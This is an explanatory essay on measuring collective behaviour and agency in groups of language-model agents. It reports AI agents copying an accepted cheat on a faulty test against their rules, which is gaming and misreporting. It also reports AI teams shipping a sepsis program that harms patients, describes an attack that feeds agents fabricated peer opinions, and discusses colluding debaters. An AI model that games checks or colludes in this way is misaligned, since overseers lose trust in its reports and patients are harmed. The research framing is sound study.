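An analyst needs a list of states, and in principle a single language model already has one. Its state is the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at once, and each new token (a word or part of a word) moves it to another state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) works through this description. With T possible tokens and a window of K tokens, there are about Tᴷ states. If T and K are both 100,000, the number of states is a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) reduces the count by leaving out strings that make no sense. But even if only ten tokens could plausibly follow any text, the number of states for one agent would still have more than 100,000 digits.

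The microscale therefore has to be something coarser, such as each agent's latest vote, guess or file. Each state then stands for many different texts, so the analyst has to decide how to put an agent in that state. For example, the analyst could set an agent to "has cheated" by editing its memory or by forging a message from a teammate, and the two methods may have different effects. In experiments on programming tasks in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents were shown a cheat that had passed an automatic check. All 84 agents copied it when it appeared as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 did when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

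If agents remember earlier rounds, the votes alone don't form a Markov chain, because two groups with the same votes in one round may behave differently in the next. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) lists long memory as one of the main reasons a simple model of a group can fail. An analyst can add the remembered history to the state, which greatly increases the number of states, or erase the agents' memory after every step, which changes the group being measured.

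De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took the second course, and their study comes closest to a measured transition matrix. Each agent in a group supports one of two opinions. At every step the researchers pick an agent at random, show it a shuffled list of everyone else's opinions, and ask which one it wants to support. The agent has no memory and doesn't even see its own previous answer. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted one formula:

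P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β is the strength of the majority's influence and h is the model's own leaning. Because the list is part of the prompt, an analyst can set m to any value, including values the group would never reach by itself.

The group's state can make a large difference to the outcome. Fifty agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", and consistently settled on the first. When 90% of them started with the second opinion, with the same model and instructions, almost every run ended with the second.

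Turning P(m) into a matrix for the whole group still requires choosing a time step. If the step is a single answer, 49 of the 50 opinions stay the same, so the microscale would have a high EI mainly because opinions persist. A step in which every agent answers once would show more about how the agents affect one another.

How well a macroscale describes a group also depends on what each agent sees. In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, everyone sees everyone else, so the number of agents holding each opinion is a natural macroscale. Itkin, who replaced language-model agents with simple fitted rules, argues that an average describes a group well when all its members react to the same group-wide figure. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If agents react to their own neighbours or community instead, the error may never disappear. Size alone can also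 make a macroscale look more deterministic. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that, in a simple coordination game, simulations of groups above a critical size converged to deterministic predictions.

### One group, four distributions

The analyst must also decide how often to set each state. Language-model agents allow at least three options: setting all states equally often, matching how often they occur in a safety test, or matching how often they occur in deployment. The choice matters most for a group that rarely visits some of its states.

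Some groups of agents almost never agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) ran 20 simulations of 50 agents with each of several models. GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. These models are old, but the theory behind the result is general. If agents have no preference of their own and β is below 1, the group fluctuates around an even split.

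Suppose that β is 0.5, h is 0 and there are 51 agents, so each sees 50 other votes. An agent that sees an even split chooses at random. One that sees a unanimous list joins the others 73% of the time. The mutual information between the list and the agent's reply depends heavily on which lists the agent sees:

| Lists the agent sees | Bits about its reply |
|---|---|
| Every possible list of 50 votes, equally often | 0.004 |
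| Lists that arise when the group runs by itself | 0.007 |
| Every vote count from 0 to 50, equally often | 0.06 |
| Only unanimous lists, half for each opinion | 0.16 |

The first row is the EI of a description that records every vote, and the third is the EI of one that records only the count. By the first theory, moving to the count multiplies causal power by about sixteen. But the agent responds only to the count under both descriptions, so the whole gain comes from the change in distribution, as in the eight-state chain. Nearly all possible lists of votes are close to an even split, so setting every count equally often makes lopsided lists much more common.

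A safety tester who used only unanimous lists would report more than twenty times as much influence as the group exerts in deployment. That would be misleading in a test of the pressure agents normally put on one another, but less so in a test of resistance to attack. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an attacker could show an agent fabricated opinions from its peers, and the attacker could make them unanimous.

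### Ten agents guess a number

Researchers can estimate synergy from recordings without building a transition matrix. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) does this with a guessing game that Robert Goldstone and colleagues developed for people. Each agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing.

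Agents do badly in this game when they all do the same thing. Suppose there are ten agents, the target is 64, and each agent guesses the midpoint of the range that remains. Their total is too low (60) if they all guess 6 and too high (70) if they all guess 7. They can win if six of them guess 6 and four guess 7, but no agent receives a message about which number to choose.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents, then chose groups of ten for the main experiment because they seemed to find the task hardest. The main experiment had three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the plain condition, agents received the rules, the history of the game and advice to guess midpoints. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer living in Berlin. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the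 others might guess and adjust to complement them.

To measure coordination, Riedl recorded each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the target and classed the deviations as high or low. One measure was the practical criterion of Rosas and colleagues, where the chosen feature was the amount by which the total missed the target. A second estimated, for each of the 45 possible pairs in a group, the synergy in the pair's present guesses about its next guesses. A third measured how much information each of the 120 possible triplets carried about the group's next miss.

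Short recordings can produce positive scores by luck, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the real one if shuffling makes no difference:

| Condition | Practical criterion, p | Groups with significant pair synergy | Triplets predict the next miss, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | below 0.001 | 37% | 0.97 |
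| Personas | below 0.001 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Personas, told to think about the others | 0.02 | 18% | below 0.001 |

Riedl removed steady trends over time, then calculated the p-values in the table from tests across all the groups in each condition. There was synergy in every condition by the practical criterion. The result for the pair measure is less clear, because the same kind of test gave a p-value of 0.099 for the groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents.

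Those groups were the only ones in which triplets predicted the next miss, yet they had the weakest evidence of synergy. Three agents' guesses gave little more information about the next miss than the guesses of the best pair among them. Riedl suggests that the agents were adjusting to the group's total rather than forming relationships with particular teammates. This makes sense because the agents are told only about the total.

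The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups won, so detectable coordination brought no clear overall advantage. Riedl did find that groups were more likely to win when synergy and redundancy were both high, and suggests that a group needs agents who contribute different things while aiming at the same target. There was also some evidence that the instruction to think about others improved results by increasing synergy, but the 95% confidence interval for that effect reached zero. Comparing successful and unsuccessful groups is difficult because a game ends when the group wins, so unsuccessful groups have longer recordings and more time to develop synergy. Riedl used only the first ten rounds for this analysis and adjusted for games that had ended sooner.

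### Why so few groups pass

Only 21 of the 600 groups (about 3.5%) individually passed the practical criterion at the 5% threshold, fewer than the 30 or so expected to pass by chance if there were no synergy. Yet when Riedl pooled the p-values of all the groups, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

The pooled test uses Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from many separate tests:

X = −2 Σ ln p

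If no group has a real effect, each adds 2 to this sum on average, for a total of about 1,200. If every group instead has a p-value of 0.25, none of them passes, but each adds 2.77, for a total of 1,664. The probability of reaching such a total by chance is below 10⁻¹⁶. A slight tendency in hundreds of groups can therefore be overwhelming evidence of an effect, even if no single group provides good evidence.

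Riedl's appendix compares each group's score with the median score of its own shuffled versions. Before Riedl removed trends over time, at least three quarters of the groups scored above that median, typically by 0.19 bits. Afterward, the typical difference fell to 0.07 bits, and more than a quarter of the groups scored below the median. Individual games also contain little data, since about 23% of them ended before the tenth round. The result therefore supports a claim about GPT-4.1 groups in general, but it can't show that the members of a particular group were coordinating.

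Agents may also beat shuffled data for reasons other than coordination. According to the appendix, the main shuffle reorders blocks of rounds for all the agents together. This preserves what the agents did at the same moment but breaks the connection between one block and the next. Agents with steady habits could beat this baseline while ignoring one another, like the independent fish in the earlier example. The main text instead describes shifting the agents' records in time relative to one another, which would be a better test of coordination.

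Riedl also used a stricter baseline of simulated agents that guess midpoints and never coordinate. The practical criterion still gave a positive result overall, but the pair measure's results varied more with the method of analysis. With guesses sorted into three classes instead of two, only the groups told to think about the others had significant synergy beyond the simulated agents. When Riedl removed only steady trends, those same groups were the only ones without it.

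Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition:

| Model | Success rate, lowest to highest condition | Practical criterion, pooled p | Triplets predict the next miss, pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% to 14% | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% to 61% | 0.015 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% to 75% | 0.662 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 51% to 71% | below 0.001 | 1.000 |

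With Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of groups passed the practical criterion individually, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1. A p-value this close to 1 is as surprising as one close to 0, because it means most groups scored lower than their shuffled versions. This is probably because the practical criterion penalises redundancy, the information that agents share. In most of these groups, the agents moved together, swinging back and forth between too high and too low.

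Pair synergy was significant in the pooled tests for all four models, and Riedl concludes that the capacity for synergy is robust among the more capable ones. The finding that triplets add little to pairs is less general, since triplets showed a gain over pairs in the pooled tests for every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

The Qwen3 agents got stuck when they learned, for instance, that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, because they treated the feedback as if it concerned only their own guess. Riedl gave them an extra instruction to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were reconsidering it more than once. This helped them finish, but it could also have made their guesses more predictable from round to round without improving their coordination.

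### Influence, synergy and acting as one

Riedl randomised the prompts but measured synergy from patterns in what the agents then did. Two studies from November 2026 instead measured the effects of changing an agent's surroundings or a team's organisation.

Vaid gave agents programming tasks in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The rules forbade cheating and required agents to report such problems. Some agents saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% with no cheat in the record to 86% with one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

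These figures are enough to calculate the EI of one link, from the record to the next agent. If half the records contain a cheat, the link carries 0.49 bits for GPT-4.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. If only one record in a hundred contains a cheat, the figure for GPT-4.1 falls to 0.02 bits, although its agents are just as easily influenced.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds when nobody posted warnings. On a second problem it didn't spread, so the neighbours' influence depends on the task.

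This is strong evidence of influence between members, but not of synergy. A single teammate's cheat was enough to change what an agent did, so the agent didn't need to combine information from several teammates. In the experiments with a planted record, the influence also ran in only one direction. Conversely, a positive synergy score doesn't establish influence, since the two agents who only repeated their own votes also had one.

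*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both on the data provided. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

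The researchers attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. That figure may be too high, because the language model used to find the behaviours in the transcripts had information on how each program had performed. All five models in the study were versions of Claude, and in a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them.

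Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification and a safety lead, a coder with authority to change any part of the program. A team with a safety lead behaves more like a careful single agent, but it doesn't necessarily have more synergy. It may be more like the group that copies its leader, since the improvement depends largely on one member taking responsibility for the whole program.

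The organisation of the unsafe teams caused the harm, and it could do so without the teams having goals of their own. Their members worked together and produced something worse than one of them would have produced alone, and the transcripts suggest that often nobody was checking the whole program. An investigator looking for collective agents who saw only the result could mistake it for evidence that the team had a goal, such as saving money at the patients' expense.

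## The view that a group is one agent when one goal predicts it

To test whether the sepsis team was trying to save money, an engineer could make treatment free and have the team write the program again. If the team had been sacrificing patients to cut costs, it would no longer have a reason to miss cases, but if the problem was that nobody checked the whole program, the new version might miss just as many.

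Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one decision-maker pursuing one goal, correctly predicts how the group responds when somebody changes its circumstances. The members don't have to share the goal or even know about it, so the criterion also covers an accidental "super-agent" with goals of its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes such emergent goals from emergent capabilities. A team that breaks into a network when no member could have done so alone has a new capability, but the break-in may not have been the team's goal.

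### Responding to changed consequences

The criterion builds on earlier work about single agents in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

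The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way one time in four. Running right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse runs right. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it runs left. The mouse should also run left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that it slips three times in four.

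To calculate EI, an analyst sets a system's state without changing its transition matrix. Here the analyst changes a rule that connects actions to consequences and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing actions changes in response. Kenton and colleagues call such rules mechanisms.

### An actor and a critic

Many systems that learn by trial and error from rewards have two parts. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with a single decision, in which the actor's action leads to one of two states and each state gives a reward with some probability. The actor's goal is to take an action for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither part is maximising the reward. The critic scores exactly as well for correctly predicting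 a 10% chance of reward as for correctly predicting a 90% chance.

Suppose that going left leads to the second state with probability 0.2 and going right leads there with probability 0.9. The first state pays with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8. A critic that has learned all this predicts 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 for left and 0.73 for right:

| Change | Prediction for left | Prediction for right | Actor's choice | Choice that maximises reward |
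|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.73 | Right | Right |
| The states swap rewards | 0.66 | 0.17 | Left | Left |
| The states swap rewards, but somebody freezes the critic | 0.24 | 0.73 | Right | Left |

In the first two rows, the pair behaves like a single agent that wants the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid causal abstraction of the pair.

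Their proof resolves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. One plausible diagram of the system shows only the critic as an agent, and implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. This could falsely reassure a safety analyst, because the system as a whole does steer towards reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a single-agent diagram would also be accurate, but hadn't shown why.

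The single-agent model makes the wrong prediction in the third row, but this doesn't count against it under the rules of the test, because the model contains no critic and so has nothing that corresponds to freezing one. Jørgensen and colleagues require every intervention on the simpler model to have a counterpart in the detailed one, but not the reverse, and they think any further restriction should depend on the context. The modeller's choice of interventions can therefore decide whether the pair counts as one agent. The single goal is enough to predict what a fully trained system will do in a new environment, but someone worried about tampering with the critic needs a model with both parts.

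The third row also describes an ordinary system just after its environment has changed, before the critic has adjusted. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe settled behaviour and don't cover the learning that leads to it.

### Goals that fit anything

If any goal is allowed, some goal will fit any system. For example, a decision-maker with a constant utility function values every outcome equally, so no action is better than any other and whatever it does is rational. The rock in the pipe could then be a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description is never wrong only because it doesn't really predict anything.

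They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that fits its supposed goal and also responds differently to the same information in at least two sets of circumstances. The rock fails this test, but the mouse passes because it runs right when the cheese is arranged one way and left when it is arranged another.

The definition is still weak because, taken literally, it makes a lawn a non-trivial agent. A lawn that grows deeper roots under a new watering schedule reacts differently to the same dry day, and a constant utility function fits the lawn as well as it fits the rock. A proposed goal is informative only if it also rules out some of the ways the system might have responded.

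Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that can rule out agency at the higher level. It has three conditions:

1. The simpler model is a valid abstraction of the group, and every intervention on it has a counterpart in the detailed model.
2. The simpler model keeps every distinction in the information on which its decision-maker acts.
3. Each part of the group that contributes to the decision follows a fixed rule, whatever happens to the mechanisms in the rest of the system.

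If all three hold, the decision-maker in the simpler model is at most a trivial agent, because fixed rules always give the same responses to the same information, and describing those responses more coarsely can't make them different.

The second condition excludes cases in which a group only appears to adapt. Suppose a group of agents always accepts requests from inside a company and refuses requests from outside, and the simpler model records only that a request arrived. If the share of inside requests rises from 10% to 90%, so does the share that the group accepts. The group then seems to have adapted, although no member has changed its rule.

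The third condition is harder to apply to language models. A model's weights are usually frozen after training, so it follows a fixed rule for continuing text. If the whole prompt counts as information, the proposition implies that a group of such models can't be a non-trivial agent. But if part of the prompt counts as a member's rule, the group may qualify, since somebody can tell the members that the consequences of their actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues meet a similar problem, because their definition excludes most trained policies on their own but counts a policy together with its training process as an agent.

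*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, which can find an agent in one version of a model but not in an essentially identical version, only because the first represents some variables as mechanisms. The paper instead measures goal-directedness on a continuous scale, using ordinary causal models. The criticism also applies to the criterion for groups, which relies on the same distinction between mechanisms and other variables.

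The proposition could apply to AI debate, where two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate becomes unsafe if the two systems secretly pursue a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like theirs could help rule this out, but debaters who adapt to each other wouldn't meet the third condition.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

In practice, a single goal will rarely predict a group perfectly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close it comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's pollution and Q is the world total, each citizen's utility is:

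U = aq − bq² − dQ²

The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Taxes or public campaigns reduce citizens' taste for pollution, a, by varying amounts. Jørgensen and colleagues then calculate the equilibrium, in which no citizen could do better by changing only their own behavior.

The simpler model replaces the citizens with five agents, one per country, whose utilities have the same form. A neural network learns from 1,000 interventions how changes in the citizens' tastes translate into changes in the countries' goals, and the researchers test it on 500 more. They compare its average error with that of a baseline that ignores the intervention and always predicts the original pollution levels:

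| Voting method | Error of the single-agent models | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them give them a reason to be honest. The country then chooses the pollution level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so each country is exactly equivalent to one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues knew this in advance. The remaining error comes from the neural network, not from the countries falling slightly short of being agents.

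Under the third method, each country picks a citizen at random and does what that citizen wants. Every decision then serves a definite goal, but nobody can predict whose. If the same citizen ruled permanently, that citizen's utility function would predict the country exactly. Like EI in the example of the three voters, the criterion can therefore treat a group that decides jointly and a group that obeys a leader as equally unified.

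The good scores for the other two methods are also less informative than they look. In the simpler model, a country with goal parameters A, B and D pollutes at the level q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q. Rearranging this gives:

A/B = 2[q + (D/B)Q]

So some set of goals explains whatever the five countries do. Suppose a perverse country pollutes more whenever its citizens come to like pollution less. The network could learn to give that country a stronger taste for pollution after each campaign, and its predictions would be excellent. A low error therefore shows that the outcome depends on the citizens in a regular way a network can learn, but not that the country has a stable goal.

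A stricter test would hold a country's goal fixed and change something else. Jørgensen and colleagues partly do this when they estimate D/B. They intervene only on the citizens of other countries and observe how a country's pollution changes with the world total. They recover the true value perfectly for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, but the median vote has no known true value to compare with their estimate. They describe the whole simulation as a proof of concept, and it is most useful as a demonstration of how to set up such a test.

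The improvement also depends on the distribution of interventions. Citizens' tastes start between 0.35 and 0.65, and no intervention lowers them by more than 0.1. If the interventions were a tenth as strong, the baseline's error for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting would fall to about 0.125, because pollution changes in proportion to tastes. If the network's error stayed at 0.062, its improvement would be only about 50%, although the countries would be just as unified.

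An exact abstraction avoids this problem because it has to match the detailed model under every permitted intervention, however rare. The distribution matters once researchers accept an approximate match and average the errors. Either way, they have to decide which interventions to permit. The simulation doesn't include bribing officials or changing the voting method, and a model that predicts the effects of a tax may be useless for predicting those of a bribe.

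### Beliefs, desires and the ability to act

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a different standard in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they treat three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to bring about what it wants, and the capacity to act on both. For example, if you believe there is tea in the kitchen and want some, you go there.

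In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List distinguishes this from Daniel Dennett's view that anything is an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts what it does. List regards such predictions as good evidence of agency, but holds that being an agent means meeting the three conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues are closer to Dennett. They don't claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency, and they don't test for beliefs.

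The two standards probably agree about the actor and critic. The critic's predictions represent the likely results of each action, and the actor is organised to choose the action with the best prediction. It is less clear whether the standards agree about the simulated countries, because the voting method combines preferences but the simulation doesn't specify any collective view of the world for a country to act on.

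List doesn't count all cooperation as group agency. Workers who go on strike together may share an intention and achieve something jointly, but each worker remains a separate agent. A random collection of pedestrians has even less claim to be a group agent. Firms and states are better candidates because economists and political scientists need to treat them as agents to explain what they do.

List and Pettit also expect a group agent to be reasonably consistent, and majority voting can prevent this. In an example that the philosopher Marc Champagne (2014) takes from their book, three people vote on whether to raise taxes, whether to cut spending, and whether to do at least one of the two. The first person favours only the tax rise, the second favours only the cut, and the third wants neither. Each person's views are consistent, but by majority vote the group rejects the tax rise, rejects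 the cut, and decides to do at least one of them.

A group can avoid such contradictions by voting on separate questions and deriving its decision from the answers. It may then do something that every member opposes. Suppose three AI agents release a program only if it works, is safe and is within budget, and each agent doubts a different condition:

| | Works | Safe | Within budget | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
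| First agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group settles each condition by majority and then follows its rule, it releases the program, even though all three agents would have voted against doing so. The members' views and the group's procedure fully explain this decision. A group can in this way acquire an aim that none of its members has, although one such decision would not establish a lasting goal.

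Champagne doubts that List and Pettit have shown that group agents exist. Treating a group as an agent is something the observer does, and other explanations of the group's behaviour may work just as well. Champagne especially objects that their account lets people belong to a group agent without knowing it exists, and thinks such claims would be almost impossible to disprove. For groups of AI systems, the main concern is that the members could form a group agent without knowing it. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a way to test for this, provided that the investigator names the goal and the interventions beforehand. Otherwise the investigator can always choose a new goal to fit the result, as the neural network could for the perverse country.

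Other definitions based on goals are looser. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats a collective as one entity if it can set and achieve goals, even without a single chain of command. Its example is Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared name of a group of mathematicians who set out to rewrite modern mathematics in the 1930s. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) looks at the members' goals instead. By its definition, a planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to produce code aren't a society, but competing traders are. Jørgensen and colleagues could count either group as one agent, since their definition allows even a market whose buyers and sellers have different objectives.

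### Where causal emergence gives a different answer

Having the same goal is not enough to make two agents one. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a game that can be described as a choice between left and right, with the better side marked. The players get 2 points if both choose the marked side, 1 if both choose the other side, and nothing if they choose different sides. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the marked side. But two players who each respond only to what the other is doing can get stuck on the worse side, because neither gains by switching alone. If each player instead chooses on the assumption that the other will follow, both pick the marked side, and the pair counts as one agent.

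To calculate EI, suppose the pair plays repeatedly and the mark stays where it is. Players who only respond will copy each other's last choice. The mark and the two choices give eight possible states. The table also includes two lights wired to one switch, with the position of the switch in place of the mark. In each case, the merged description records only the mark or the switch:

| System | EI, detailed | Effectiveness, detailed | Effectiveness, merged | One agent with one goal? |
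|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who copy each other's last choice | 3 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Players who each expect the other to follow | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| Two lights wired to one switch | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | No |

The two approaches agree that the players who copy each other gain nothing from a single description. They disagree about the lights, which have the same transition matrix as the coordinated players and therefore the same scores. To tell these two systems apart, somebody has to change what earns points. If choosing the unmarked side starts to earn 2 points and the players know it, both will move there, while the lights will keep following the switch. EI stays at 1 bit in both systems, so comparing the scores before and after the change wouldn't reveal the difference either.

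The two views can also disagree in the other direction. Romeo has an obvious goal when he walks down the street to Juliet's house, and he would presumably turn round if she moved to the other end, but his walk shows no causal emergence under either of Hoel's theories.

The two approaches use different evidence. Causal emergence is measured under one set of rules, while the goal criterion depends on whether behaviour changes in the direction the goal predicts when the rules change. An advantage of causal emergence is that an investigator can look for it without first guessing what a group might want. A group may fail the goal test only because nobody has thought of the right goal.

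Researchers sometimes treat evidence of synergy as evidence that a group has its own goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Riedl's guessing game as a case of agents organising themselves into "integrated, goal-directed units". Riedl found evidence of synergy, but the goal of reaching the target came from the rules that every agent received. To test whether a group had developed its own goal, a researcher would have to propose one that differs from the instructions, such as keeping the game going for as long as possible. The researcher would then change what ends the game, tell the agents, and see whether their guesses change as that goal predicts.
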